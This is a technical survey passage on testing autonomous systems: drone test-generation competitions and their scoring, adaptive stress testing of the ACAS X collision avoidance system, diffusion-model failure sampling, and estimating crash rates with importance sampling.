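In *AmbieGen at the SBFT 2024 Tool Competition*, Humeniuk and Khomh (2024) describe using the path planner to decide which layouts to simulate in full. Like their later tool RILaST, AmbieGen favours layouts with long planned routes.

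Half credit for tests that nobody reran gave large submissions an advantage. On the mission CS2, WOGAN-UAV submitted 61 tests and beat CAMBA, which submitted 36, by 12.55 to 11.84. Without that credit, CAMBA would have won by about 8.5 to 6.2. On CS4, DeepHyperion-UAV came first with ten tests. TUMB submitted 135 and came second with a score of 7.12, which would have been 1.8 without the half credit.

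Many of the submitted tests were not critical when the organisers reran them. Shrinah and colleagues counted from the contest data that only 4 of WOGAN-UAV's 20 rerun tests on CS4 were critical, and none of CAMBA's were. The tools were supposed to submit failing tests, so some of these layouts may have produced a near miss once but not in the rerun. Half credit for the rest of a submission is generous when so few of the rerun tests were critical.

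### 2025: separate ranks for danger and variety

For the second edition, each tool chose the 20 tests it wanted to have scored, and the others earned nothing. The organisers ranked the tools on each of three missions by failure score, which comes from the same test scores as before, and separately by diversity. They added up the ranks over the missions and combined the sums:

overall rank = 0.75 × failure ranks + 0.25 × diversity ranks.

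A lower number is better. To measure diversity, they divided the area shared by each pair of tests by the area the pair covers together. They then added up these overlaps, divided the total by the number of tests, and subtracted the result from 1. The published formula does not specify whether the areas are those of the boxes or the flights. Taken literally, it also favours small submissions. Five tests form ten pairs, or two per test, while 20 tests form 190 pairs, or 9.5 per test, so the same average overlap lowers the larger set's score by almost five times as much.

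Teams could enter through either of two events, the ICST conference or the SBFT workshop. At SBFT, two tools competed with the baseline on three missions, as Khatiri, Zohdinasab and colleagues (2025) report in *SBFT Tool Competition 2025*. Shrinah and Bennett give the combined results for both events, with the missions in the order CS2, CS4, CS5:

| Tool | Critical tests among those rerun | Failure score, total | Diversity | Overall rank |
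|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-Random | 7, 12, 5 | 17.26 | 0.86, 0.87, 0.82 | 6.50 |
| Evolv-1 | 12, 2, 6 | 13.04 | 0.88, 0.82, 0.85 | 7.75 |
| TGen-UQ | 1, 1, 0 | 1.95 | 1.00, 0.94, 0.89 | 10.75 |
| PALM | 1, 20, 19 | 4.52 | 0.57, 0.42, 0.46 | 12.00 |
| Surrealist (baseline) | 11, 3, 1 | 6.21 | 0.21, 0.20, 0.18 | 12.00 |
| OptObstacles | 1, 0, 0 | 0.44 | 0.93, 0.92, 0.89 | 13.25 |

*TGen-UQ at the ICST 2025 Tool Competition* (Javadi and Birchler, 2025) describes a program that learns by trial and error where to place obstacles. It uses upper confidence bounds, a rule that adds a bonus to the estimated value of any option the program has seldom tried. The rule is meant to make the program return to promising placements without neglecting the others. In the contest, TGen-UQ submitted only 17 tests, spread them widely, and produced two critical tests on three missions. It still finished ahead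 of PALM, which produced 40 critical tests.

The order of the two tools depended on the weight given to diversity. PALM ranked slightly better than TGen-UQ on failures, with ranks adding up to 11 against 13, but much worse on diversity, with 15 against 4. PALM would have finished ahead if diversity had counted for less than about 15 percent. Ranking also discards the size of a difference. PALM's total failure score was more than twice TGen-UQ's, but its failure ranks over the three missions were only two places better in total.

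According to ICST's contest programme, PALM came from the same team as TUMB. On CS4, PALM's 20 critical tests earned 3.58 points, while Pseudo-Random's 12 earned 9.30. PALM averaged about 0.18 points per critical test, roughly what a three-box test earns if the drone passes just over a metre away during a six-minute flight. Counting critical tests therefore makes PALM look stronger than it was by the contest's own measure of severity.

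The diversity score's worst flaw is that it includes tests in which nothing went wrong. OptObstacles found no critical tests on CS5 and still shared the highest diversity score there. In their own earlier trials, described in *OptObstacles at the SBFT 2025 Tool Competition*, Jiang and Babikian (2025) saw more near misses than full failures. Failure-region coverage would give no credit to a submission without failures. A rule closer to that measure would compare only the critical tests with one another.

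### A winner that did not search

In *Pseudo-Random UAV Test Generation Using Low-Fidelity Path Simulator*, Shrinah and Eder (2025) worked out which layouts should trouble the obstacle-avoidance planner and drew random variants of them. Their tool, Pseudo-Random, won the 2025 competition without using earlier results to steer later tests.

The first box lies at an angle across the flight path, with a third of its length on one side and two thirds on the other. The planner gives priority to headings close to the direction of the goal, so the drone goes around the shorter side and turns back towards the goal once past the end of the box. A second box, perpendicular to the first and 1.75 times as long, stands close enough to force the drone through the gap in an S-shaped curve. This resembles Hamlet and Taylor's suspicion testing, since the testers target a weakness they already suspect.

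Each layout then goes through a simple simulator that contains the same planner but replaces the drone's flight dynamics with a few rules, such as a top speed of 3 m/s. Only layouts with a predicted clearance under 1.5 m go on to the full simulator and count against the budget. Shrinah and Eder describe the simple simulator as ten times faster, but a later talk by Shrinah and Bennett gives 1.5 hours for a thousand tests instead of 100 hours, which is nearly 70 times faster.

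More than half of its total failure score came from one mission, CS4, where its layouts were by far the most productive. Evolv-1, which Lechthaler, Prandi and colleagues built on an evolutionary algorithm (*Evolv-1 at the ICST 2025 Tool Competition*, 2025), had the highest failure score on the other two missions but came fifth on CS4.

### Predicting clearance with a network

Shrinah, Bennett and Eder then replaced the simple simulator with a surrogate model, a small neural network that assesses a thousand tests in about 65 seconds. It takes ten numbers, five for each of two boxes, and predicts the drone's closest approach.

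A network trained on one mission would normally be of little use on another, where the drone flies in a different direction through a different part of the rectangle. The researchers trained theirs on a single reference mission, a straight flight up the middle. For a new mission, they choose the stretch of the route with the most room for boxes around it, then shift and rotate the map so that stretch lines up with the reference flight. The network assesses layouts in these coordinates, and the researchers convert the chosen layouts back to the mission's original coordinates.

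This assumes that two boxes in the same position relative to the drone's path should cause the same trouble wherever the path runs. That is only approximately true, because the drone may arrive at a different speed or heading, and other parts of its route may also pass the boxes.

The training data came from 2,716 runs in the full simulator. For each test, a constrained-random generator picked a combination of categories, such as how far a box juts into the path and which of eight directions the second box lies in, and then drew random values within them. Like partition testing, this keeps common layouts from crowding out rarer ones. About 10 percent of the tests (265) were critical.

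Test generation has three phases, and only the last uses the full simulator:

1. *Criticality.* The generator produces batches of random layouts, and the network predicts the clearance for each. A list as long as the simulation budget keeps the layouts with the smallest predictions. This repeats 100 times.
2. *Diversity.* For another 100 rounds, the program draws new layouts, discards those with a predicted clearance above 1.5 m, and tries swapping the others into the list. It keeps the swap that makes the boxes on the list most varied.
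3. *Verification.* The full simulator runs every layout on the list, and the program submits those that prove critical.

The program therefore fills its list with dangerous tests before replacing some of them to add variety, but it never accepts a new test that the network rates as safe. Any mistake by the network can waste a run or exclude a real failure. The phase three results show which runs were wasted, but nobody simulated the rejected layouts, so the number of missed failures is unknown.

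Shrinah and colleagues applied the method to the three missions that all editions share, once with 200 runs per mission and once with 100. Of the 900 runs, 375 were critical, a hit rate of 42 percent. The rate was 38 percent with 200 runs per mission and 49 percent with 100, perhaps because a list of 200 has to include less promising layouts.

With a 42 percent hit rate, most of the tests on the lists were not critical, even though the method had selected them for low predicted clearance. The network's typical error (root mean square) was 0.50 m on reference-mission tests left out of its training, but 0.71 m on CS4, 1.35 m on CS2 and 1.46 m on CS5, which is nearly as large as the 1.5 m threshold. The researchers attribute the difference to the routes. The drone crosses the box area once on CS4, twice on CS2 and three times on CS5, but the network accounts for only one crossing.

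Tests that passed verification were usually critical again when repeated. When the researchers reran the selected tests three times each, 58 of 60 were critical under the 2025 rules and 53 of 60 under the 2024 rules. For PALM, the most reliable of the 2025 contestants, the figure was 40 of 60.

### First under two sets of rules

The contest organisers publish their data, such as the missions, submitted tests and scoring details that Khatiri, Zohdinasab and colleagues (2025) released in *ICST 2025 UAV testing competition*. Shrinah and colleagues used these to work out where their method would have placed. By their calculation, it would have come first under both the 2024 rules, with 57.80 points against 23.30 for WOGAN-UAV, and the 2025 rules, with an overall rank of 4.75 against 8.5 for Pseudo-Random.

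These are the researchers' own calculations, made with access to earlier rivals' results, and they cover only three of the six missions from 2024. The choice of missions affects the rankings, since TUMB, which came within two points of winning the real contest, places fourth among the original contestants on these three.

The 2024 result also depends on the credit for large submissions. On CS4, the surrogate method submitted 88 tests and scored 20.32. Its 20 rerun tests account for only about 7.5 points, slightly less than the 7.74 that DeepHyperion-UAV earned with ten tests. The 2025 result is more convincing because only 20 tests per mission counted, and the surrogate method had the highest failure score on two missions and the second highest on the third.

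### 2026: varied boxes and varied flights

For the third edition, the organisers split diversity into input diversity, which concerns the boxes, and output diversity, which concerns the flights. Each now counts for 25 percent of the score, and failure ranks count for the other 50 percent.

The organisers calculate input diversity by dividing the total area the boxes cover, counting overlapping ground only once, by the average area of one box. They multiply the result by 1 + CV, where CV is the standard deviation of the box areas divided by their average. Forty boxes of equal size score 40 if none overlap and 1 if all stand on the same spot. Forty boxes that don't overlap score 60 if their areas have a CV of 0.5.

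For output diversity, the organisers use dynamic time warping to measure the distance between each flight and the flight most similar to it, then average these distances. The measure is sensitive to duplicates, so twenty flights that consist of ten very different routes, each flown twice, score close to zero.

Shrinah and colleagues rescored three 2026 contestants alongside their own method. The missions are again in the order CS2, CS4, CS5:

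| Tool | Critical tests among those rerun | Failure score, total | Input diversity | Output diversity | Overall rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligent-UAV-Gen | 20, 4, 19 | 47.68 | 10.7, 6.9, 8.6 | 4.1, 3.1, 3.1 | 5.50 |
| Surrogate method | 20, 19, 19 | 31.93 | 39.1, 16.9, 32.8 | 2.7, 1.4, 2.4 | 6.50 |
| TLQD | 7, 4, 10 | 16.90 | 9.8, 16.7, 4.7 | 23.3, 14.4, 39.6 | 8.25 |
| Surrealist | 17, 4, 0 | 20.69 | 2.8, 2.7, 3.0 | 1.0, 2.7, 4.3 | 9.75 |

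The surrogate method had the most varied boxes (input diversity) on every mission, but its flights were among the least varied (output diversity), which kept it out of first place. If input diversity had carried the full 50 percent for variety, the method would have come first, with 4.5 against 5.5 for Intelligent-UAV-Gen.

Its input diversity is high partly because phase two maximises the same formula that the 2026 rules use for scoring. Shrinah and colleagues suggest two reasons for the similar flights. The method places boxes only in a limited zone around one stretch of the route. It also tends to produce small boxes, which a drone can avoid with a slight swerve.

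Small boxes probably explain the high input score as well. The marked rectangle measures 70 by 40 metres, or 2,800 square metres. Forty boxes of 4 square metres fit into it without overlapping and score 40. Boxes of 140 square metres can score at most 20 before the adjustment for varied sizes, because 20 of them would cover the whole rectangle. Small boxes can therefore raise input diversity while lowering output diversity, so a generator that tries to maximise input diversity may create many slightly different inputs that produce the same flight.

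The ICST contest calls for tests that make the drone crash or deviate significantly from its path, so how the drone flies matters more to its stated aim than how the boxes are arranged. On CS5, TLQD's output diversity, which measures how much the flights differ, was 16 times that of the surrogate method. But only 21 of TLQD's rerun tests on the three missions were critical, compared with 58 for the surrogate method, and its diversity score includes flights that passed safely. These figures don't show whether its 21 critical flights differed from one another as much as its flights did in general.

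### Counting the training runs

Shrinah and colleagues describe their method as about four times as efficient as constrained-random testing, because 42 percent of its tests were critical, compared with 10 percent for constrained-random tests. The comparison leaves out the 2,716 simulation runs used to build the network. At about six minutes each, those runs took around 11 days, as much time as the current contest budget for 27 missions.

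Including the training runs, the method needed 3,616 runs to produce 375 critical tests, a hit rate of 10.4 percent. Constrained-random testing had a hit rate of 9.8 percent, so the same number of runs should have produced about 353. By the end of the study, using the network had therefore produced only about 22 more critical tests than expected from constrained-random testing.

That is too harsh if the critical tests among the training runs are also useful. Adding those 265 gives 640 critical tests, or 17.7 percent, nearly twice the random rate. A developer who would have run constrained-random tests on the reference mission anyway gets the training data without extra runs and benefits from every later run. But those 265 failures all occurred on one simple route, so for someone who has to test other missions, they are a poor substitute for failures found on those missions.

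Suppose, then, that only failures on new missions count. Let r be the hit rate of constrained-random testing on those missions and n the number of runs that the network guides. The network has repaid its training when

0.417n = r(2,716 + n).

With r at 9.8 percent, this takes about 830 runs. The researchers measured that rate only on the reference mission, so it may be different on the contest missions.

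| Random hit rate on the new missions | Guided runs to break even | Missions at 100 runs each |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 370 | 4 |
| 9.8% | 830 | 9 |
| 20% | 2,500 | 26 |

To go beyond breaking even and raise the overall hit rate to twice the random rate of 9.8 percent, the network would have to guide about 2,400 runs, or 24 missions at 100 runs each.

Constrained-random testing may also be too weak a baseline. Pseudo-Random used its simple simulator instead of a trained network and submitted 114 tests in 2025 from a budget of 300 runs. If it used the whole budget, its hit rate was 38 percent, against 49 percent for the surrogate method on the same budget. The surrogate method's advantage is more in reliability, because only 24 of the 57 Pseudo-Random tests that the organisers reran were critical. A developer with a handful of missions could therefore start with the simple simulator and use some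 of the saved runs to repeat its most promising tests.

The break-even figures also hold only if the network stays equally useful on every new mission. Errors are larger on missions that cross the box area several times, although the hit rate on CS5, which has three crossings, was still 42 percent. A change to the avoidance software could reduce the network's usefulness more, because the network was trained on how one version steers. A team that releases a new version every few missions might have to simulate a new training set before the old one has saved as much simulation as it took to produce.

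## Aircraft collision avoidance: searching for the most likely failure

The drone contest gave the same points to a plausible arrangement of boxes and to one that no drone would ever meet. Ignoring likelihood is a bigger problem when the tests involve human pilots, because almost any encounter between two aircraft can end in a collision if someone flies badly enough. A search for the smallest distance between the aircraft may return an encounter in which one pilot dives at the other aircraft in the last few seconds, too late for any software to help.

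In *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*, Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues proposed searching for the most likely path to a failure. They tested a prototype of ACAS X, which the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing to replace TCAS, which large airliners already carried. Both systems track nearby aircraft and, about 20 to 40 seconds before a possible collision, advise the pilot to climb, descend or hold a certain vertical speed. A run counts as a failure if it includes a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other at the same moment.

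### Adding likelihood to the objective

Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, treat an encounter as a series of decisions, one per second. The state s contains the aircraft's positions and speeds and the internal memory of the collision avoidance software. At each step the search chooses a disturbance x, which is anything that chance would otherwise decide. In the ACAS X tests, the disturbances are the pilots' own changes of speed, climb rate and turn rate. A disturbance model p(x | s) gives the probability density of each disturbance in each state. The search looks for the path that maximises

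p(x₀ | s₀) × p(x₁ | s₁) × p(x₂ | s₂) × …

among all paths that end in a failure. It learns from a reward with three parts:

- log p(x | s) for every step,
- a fixed bonus if the run ends in a failure,
- a penalty of d if it ends safely, where d is the distance at the closest approach.

Adding the logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the densities, so the more likely of two failing paths gets the higher total. The severity of a failure doesn't affect the total. The penalty guides the search towards failures, as a distance-based fitness function does.

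Suppose a drone will pass 50 metres above another in ten seconds. Each second, a gust moves the upper drone up or down by a normally distributed amount with a standard deviation of 10 metres. The run fails if the drone ends up at least 50 metres lower. On one path, a single gust pushes it down 50 metres and the other nine seconds are calm. On another, each of ten gusts pushes it down 5 metres.

With gusts measured in standard deviations, a gust of size z has a log-density of −0.92 − z²/2. In the table, the bonus is 100 and d is in metres.

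| Path | Sum of log-densities | Bonus or penalty | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gust of 50 m | −21.7 | +100 | 78.3 |
| Ten gusts of 5 m | −10.4 | +100 | 89.6 |
| No gusts | −9.2 | −50 | −59.2 |

The path with ten small gusts is about 77,000 times as likely as the one with a single huge gust, so the search ranks it higher. However, the bonus must be large enough for failures to outscore safe flights. With no bonus and d measured in kilometres, the calm run would total about −9.2 and score higher than both failures, so the search would return safe flights.

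### The tree search

The ACAS X prototype was a compiled program that did not reveal its memory, so the researchers could not save a state and return to it. Their search chooses random seeds instead. A seed is a number that fixes the simulator's random draws for one second, and the same seeds in the same order always reproduce the same flight. The search stores the seeds it has tried as a tree, with the start of the encounter at the root and one level per second. Each run goes as follows:

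1. At the root, the algorithm checks how many runs have passed through this point (N). If it has tried fewer than 0.5 × N^0.85 seeds here, it tries a new one.
2. Otherwise it picks the seed with the highest value of Q + 100 × √(ln N / n). Q is the average reward from this point onwards in earlier runs with that seed, and n is the number of those runs.
3. It does the same for each following second until it reaches a point that is not yet in the tree. It adds that point and completes the encounter with random seeds.
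4. It adds up the rewards and updates Q for every seed it chose within the tree.
5. It saves the run if the total reward is the highest so far, then returns to the root.

After 2,000 runs, the algorithm has tried only about 320 seeds for the first second, because the rule in step 1 makes it return to earlier choices. The square-root term in step 2 is a bonus for rarely tried options, like the one in TGen-UQ. When N is 1,000, a seed with ten earlier runs gets 83 extra points and a seed with 40 earlier runs gets 42. The bonus spreads runs over different pilot behaviour, while Q concentrates them on paths that are likely, close to failure or both.

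### Near collisions with ACAS X

The starting positions and the probabilities of the pilots' manoeuvres came from a statistical model of aircraft encounters that MIT Lincoln Laboratory had built from radar data covering the whole US airspace. Once ACAS X issued an advisory, the simulated pilots followed it exactly, after a delay of five seconds for the first advisory and three for later ones.

Lee and colleagues searched 100 starting positions with 2,000 runs each and found near collisions from 18 of them. For the other 82, they could not tell whether a near collision was impossible or the search had missed one. They also searched 100 encounters between three aircraft flying towards the same point, with 1,000 runs each, and found near collisions in 25.

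They then gave random sampling the same computing time as the tree search on the two-aircraft encounters. The tree search found more near collisions as the time increased, while random sampling found none. Finding none is surprising because a later version of ACAS X had a near-collision probability of 1.7 in 10,000 in a separate evaluation of nearly six million encounters from the same model. At that rate, 200,000 random runs should produce about 35 near collisions. The search experiments used noise-free sensors and perfectly obedient pilots, which may have made failures rarer. Near collisions may also come mostly from a few starting positions that a sample of 100 missed. The comparison therefore doesn't show how random testing would do if it drew a new starting position for every run.

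Many of the two-aircraft near collisions involved a pilot's delay in responding to an advisory. In one, the aircraft crossed in altitude after the advisory but before the pilot began to respond, so the pilot started climbing from below the other aircraft. In others, a pilot did the opposite of the advised manoeuvre until the delay was over. ACAS X resolved most such cases unless the manoeuvre was very aggressive. The search also found near collisions in which aircraft turned or changed altitude unusually fast, and others in which level aircraft suddenly climbed or dived towards each other just before passing. Most near collisions had several causes.

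The search's most useful finding came from the three-aircraft encounters. ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs. Normally, an aircraft that receives conflicting messages from the other two stays level while they fly around it. In some encounters, however, all three received conflicting messages and the system instructed them all to hold the same climb rate, so they converged without gaining vertical separation. The ACAS X developers already knew of this design weakness and were working on it.

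### Where the new system fails and the old one does not

Lee and colleagues compared ACAS X with TCAS by running two simulators in parallel with the same seeds, one for each system. The reward gives a bonus if ACAS X fails and subtracts the same amount if TCAS fails. It also rises as the aircraft get closer in the ACAS X simulator and farther apart in the TCAS simulator, and it includes the log-probabilities of both flights. They searched 2,700 starting positions with 3,000 runs each, saved the ten best paths from each, and repeated the search with the two systems swapped.

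| Searching for cases where | Paths with a near collision | Starting positions they came from |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS X fails and TCAS does not | 28 | 10 |
| TCAS fails and ACAS X does not | 39 | 22 |

Lee and colleagues emphasise that TCAS had 39 percent more near collisions. The last column is a better basis for comparison, because paths from the same start may be near-copies. It favours ACAS X more strongly, but if the two systems were equally weak, chance would produce a split at least as uneven as 10 to 22 about 5 percent of the time. Larger random evaluations are better evidence, and in those ACAS X reduced the probability of a near collision by 17 to 54 percent.

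A designer can learn more from the individual cases than from the totals. ACAS X tends to alert later than TCAS, which reduces unnecessary alerts but leaves less time when aircraft climb or descend fast. In one case, an aircraft was turning while climbing at over 80 feet per second. TCAS warned both pilots early enough, but ACAS X did not. TCAS failed in other ways. In one encounter, it reversed its advice after the aircraft had crossed in altitude, and the delayed responses made the aircraft cross twice more.

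Lee and colleagues also report probability densities for individual encounters, ranging from 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁹ to 2.7 × 10⁻⁴. In *Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, Lipkis and Agogino (2023) warn that readers may mistake such values for very low risks. In the drone example, the path with ten small gusts has a density of 0.00003, but the drone drops 50 metres or more in 5.7 percent of runs because many other combinations of gusts have the same effect.

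A path's density also depends on the unit used for gusts. In metres, each additional second divides the density by at least 25, but in kilometres, an additional calm second multiplies it by 40. Failures that happen at different times are therefore hard to compare, and changing the unit could change which one the search returns.

### Many versions of one failure

The main weakness of adaptive stress testing is that its best results tend to resemble one another. Lipkis and Agogino argue that the objective causes this, whatever the algorithm. The most likely failure has countless slight variations that are almost as likely, so with enough training, the top results will all be variations of it. Testers can start searches from many positions, as Lee and colleagues did, but each search then begins without information from the others.

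A direct remedy is to reward the search for finding failures that differ from one another. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, simulated two cars approaching a crossing with a pedestrian on each side. They changed the reward for a failure to a constant times the average distance between its trajectory and those of the failures already found. Both versions of the search ran for the same number of iterations, and each returned 25 failures.

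| Kind of failure | Usual reward | Reward for difference |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian approaches the stopped car | 25 | 15 |
| Car fails to brake enough for a pedestrian | 0 | 4 |
| Second car gets too close to the first | 0 | 6 |

The search with the new reward found two kinds of failure that the search with the usual one had missed, and both suggest faults in the driving software. But 15 of the 25 failures still show a pedestrian walking up to a stopped car. These figures come from one search with each reward, and the study does not report how likely the additional failures were. A single fault can also count as several failures, as in a feature map, for example if pedestrians approach from opposite sides.

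To exclude unavoidable collisions, Corso, Du and colleagues used Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formal rules for assigning blame in an accident. In a separate experiment with one pedestrian, they gave the full reward for a collision only if the car had broken these rules for more than a set share of the run. The car was not at fault in most collisions under the usual reward, but under the new one it had behaved improperly in every collision, and in most of them for more than a quarter of the run. The new reward addresses what Li and colleagues call false rejection, although the result depends on the braking and acceleration limits the tester sets in the rules.

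### Sampling from all failures

A tester can also give up looking for the peak and draw failures in proportion to their likelihood. Delecki and colleagues do this with a diffusion model, the kind of neural network that generates images by removing noise step by step. Theirs generates sequences of disturbances:

1. The simulator runs random sequences from the disturbance model and records how close each came to failure.
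2. The algorithm sets a threshold that only the most dangerous 30 or 50 percent meet.
3. The network trains on the sequences that meet the threshold, together with their distances from failure.
4. It then generates new sequences for distances between the threshold and failure. The simulator runs them, and the algorithm tightens the threshold and trains the network again until the threshold reaches failure.

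One test used software that pulls an F-16 fighter out of a dive. The aircraft starts at 600 feet with its nose 30 degrees down, and noise disturbs six of its readings at each of 200 steps, so each scenario has 1,200 numbers. Another test used the lunar lander from the first section. Each method had 100,000 simulations for training and then produced 1,000 samples. Delecki and colleagues compared these with 1,000 real failures from much longer random testing. Coverage here is the share of those real failures with at least one generated sample nearby, so common failures count for more than rare ones.

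| Method | F-16: samples that fail | F-16: coverage | Lander: samples that fail | Lander: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive stress testing | 41% | 0.2% | 91% | 3% |
| Diffusion model | 69% | 98% | 67% | 88% |

On the lander, adaptive stress testing produced more failures but represented hardly any of the real ones. It was not designed to represent them, but testers who want to know how a system usually fails would still learn little from its 912 failures. At the rates Delecki and colleagues measured, 100,000 random runs would have produced about 11 failures on the F-16 and probably none on the lander.

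A method can reach high coverage without finding many kinds of failure. Delecki and colleagues found no separate groups among the F-16 disturbances, so the 98 percent coverage measures how well the network spread its samples within one broad group. The lander is a better test of variety because its failures fall into two groups.

### A commercial truck with a smaller budget

In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) applied both methods to the driving software of a commercial autonomous truck. In the test scenario, another vehicle cuts in front of the truck on a motorway, and the disturbances are errors in that vehicle's position as perceived by the truck. Each method was trained on 1,000 runs.

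| Method | Runs after training | Collisions | Average log-probability | Computing cost per collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 2,000 | 0 | – | – |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 284 | −2,870 | $0.02 |
| Diffusion model | 300 | 9 | −1,491 | $0.52 |

Adaptive stress testing is supposed to find the most likely failures, but its collisions were far less likely than the diffusion model's. Warner and colleagues found that it added errors unrelated to the collision. The truck collides when it perceives the other vehicle too far to the left, but the search first shifted the vehicle's perceived position to the right. The reward weights probably contributed, because weighting failure too heavily produces more failures but less plausible ones. When the researchers tuned the method, raising the penalty for ending without a collision from 500 to 10,000 increased the share of runs with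 collisions from 45 to 96 percent but lowered the average log-probability from −2,465 to −5,360.

The diffusion model did much worse than in the earlier tests, where at least two thirds of its samples were failures. This is probably because its training budget was only a hundredth of the number of runs used for the F-16. At about 47 seconds a run, 100,000 runs would take 54 days.

Warner and colleagues conclude that the diffusion model finds more varied failures, but nine collisions are too few to establish this. A likely collision also isn't necessarily relevant, because in four of the nine the truck could not have braked hard enough to avoid it. The other five point to faults in the planning software. For engineers who want to fix that software, these five are probably more useful than hundreds of similar collisions that depend on extremely improbable errors. The 284 are still useful for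 reproducing a fault with little effort. When the researchers moved the cut-in point five metres in either direction, the trained search caused a collision in all 200 runs.

Lipkis and Agogino (2025) combine the two approaches in *Failure Analysis of Autonomous Systems with RL-Guided MCMC Sampling*. They first use adaptive stress testing to find a likely failure, then repeatedly make small random changes to its disturbances. They reject any change that makes the run safe. If the run still fails, they accept the change when it makes the path more likely, and otherwise with a probability equal to the new likelihood divided by the old one. This is a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo, and in the long run it samples failures in proportion to their likelihood. The samples also help estimate a failure rate.

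The search was tested on a simulated multirotor drone that has to hover inside a square. A sign error in the drone's controller switches off position corrections along the diagonals. Ten million random runs produced no failures, but the search found the diagonals within about 10,000 training runs. A further ten million runs produced a large and varied set of failures.

This is a toy problem with a planted fault, and the budget is far larger than a detailed simulator allows. The method also needs a starting failure of each kind. Because it rejects safe runs, it can move from one failure region to another only if a single random change crosses the gap between them.

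### When the disturbance model is wrong

Which failure is most likely depends on the disturbance model. Suppose the gusts in the drone example actually have a standard deviation of 3 metres in 99 seconds out of 100, and 95 metres in the remaining one. The overall standard deviation is still about 10 metres, so a tester who measured only that would not detect the difference. But the path with a single gust of 50 metres is now about 300 times as likely as the one with ten small gusts. Engineers who searched under the original model would focus on slow drift, although violent gusts cause nearly all the failures.

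Researchers often choose such models for convenience. In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, disturbances in successive seconds are independent given the current state. The sensor noise in *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) follows a normal distribution whose scale the tester sets. If a model leaves something out, no search can find the failures that depend on it. The simulated pilots in the ACAS X tests never ignored an advisory, so the results contain no near collisions caused by a pilot ignoring one.

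Warner and colleagues treated their noise model as an upper bound on the truck's real sensor errors, which they did not measure. The model's errors had a standard deviation of 2 metres in the direction of travel for a vehicle 50 metres away. They reason that if real errors are no larger, the truck should be at least as safe as in the simulation. This accounts for the size of the errors but not how long they last. If software averages ten independent errors with a standard deviation of 2 metres, the result has a standard deviation of only 0.63 metres, whereas an error of 1 metre that stays the same through all ten readings doesn't shrink. A sensor within the stated limit could therefore be more dangerous than the simulated one.

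Lipkis and Agogino consider their combined method fairly tolerant of wrong models. If new data show that gusts are stronger than assumed, testers can keep the trained search and repeat only the sampling, which moves towards the most likely failures under the new figures. This helps when the model has the wrong strength for a known disturbance, but is less likely to help when it omits a disturbance or treats lasting errors as independent.

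Expert review can catch some of these mistakes. Lee and colleagues judged that pilots make sudden manoeuvres towards another aircraft even more rarely than their model predicts, partly because real pilots get traffic alerts, which the simulator left out. These alerts warn pilots of nearby aircraft well before the first advisory. Designers could make ACAS X intervene earlier in such encounters, but it would then issue more unnecessary alerts. Designers who trusted the model's probabilities might accept those extra alerts to prevent a failure that hardly ever happens.

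## Simulated traffic: estimating how often a self-driving car crashes

In a study by Warner and colleagues, adaptive stress testing made a commercial truck collide in 284 of 300 runs. The search chose the sensor errors, so this is not the truck's crash rate on real motorways. To estimate a failure rate, a tester also needs to know how often the tested situations occur in real traffic.

### What plain sampling costs

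The simplest method is to simulate natural traffic and count the crashes. If a run ends in a crash with probability μ, the relative error after N runs is about 1/√(Nμ). If one run in 100,000 ends in a crash, reducing the error to 10 percent takes ten million runs, or nine and a half years at 30 seconds per run in CARLA. *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling* (2022) points out that an error of 1 percent at a crash rate of one in a million takes ten billion runs.

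*Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (2025) reports that it took three weeks of simulation, or about 800 million runs, to find about 5,000 failures at an intersection, even with a fast, simple simulator.

### The RAND calculation

In the RAND report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel on real roads to show that they are safe. They treat each mile as an independent trial with the same probability of failure, so the 3/N bound applies, where N is the number of failure-free miles. US traffic caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so showing with 95 percent confidence that self-driving cars match that rate takes 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

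The table gives the miles needed at 95 percent confidence for three human benchmarks, each a rate per 100 million miles. The last row is also based on an 80 percent chance that the test detects a real improvement.

| What the test should show | 1.09 deaths | 77 reported injuries | 190 reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than this, with no failures during the test | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
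| Rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% lower than this | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Small improvements are even harder to establish. Demonstrating a 5 percent reduction in deaths would take 215 billion miles of driving. Kalra and Paddock conclude that test-driving alone cannot demonstrate safety in terms of deaths and injuries.

Some of their assumptions make the task look easier than it is. They treat the human rate as exactly known, although many crashes go unreported and the death rate fell by more than a third between 1994 and 2013. They also assume the car stays the same throughout, but developers keep changing the software. On the other hand, they assume a small fleet of 100 cars. With 3,000 cars on the same schedule, 275 million miles would take five months, though 8.8 billion would still take 13 years. The argument is therefore much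 stronger for deaths than for crashes in general.

### Drawing dangerous situations more often

Importance sampling, which draws dangerous situations more often than they occur on the road, corrects for this by giving each crash a weight. Let p(x) be the real probability of situation x, and let I(x) be 1 if the car crashes in it and 0 if not. The crash rate is the sum of p(x)I(x) over all situations. Suppose the tester draws situations with different probabilities, q(x). Multiplying and dividing each term by q(x) gives

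μ = Σ q(x) × [p(x) / q(x)] × I(x).

The crash probability μ equals the average of [p(x)/q(x)] × I(x) when situations come from q. The tester therefore gives each crash the weight p(x)/q(x), adds up the weights and divides by the number of runs. This estimate is unbiased, meaning its expected value is exactly μ, as long as q(x) is above zero for every real situation in which the car can crash.

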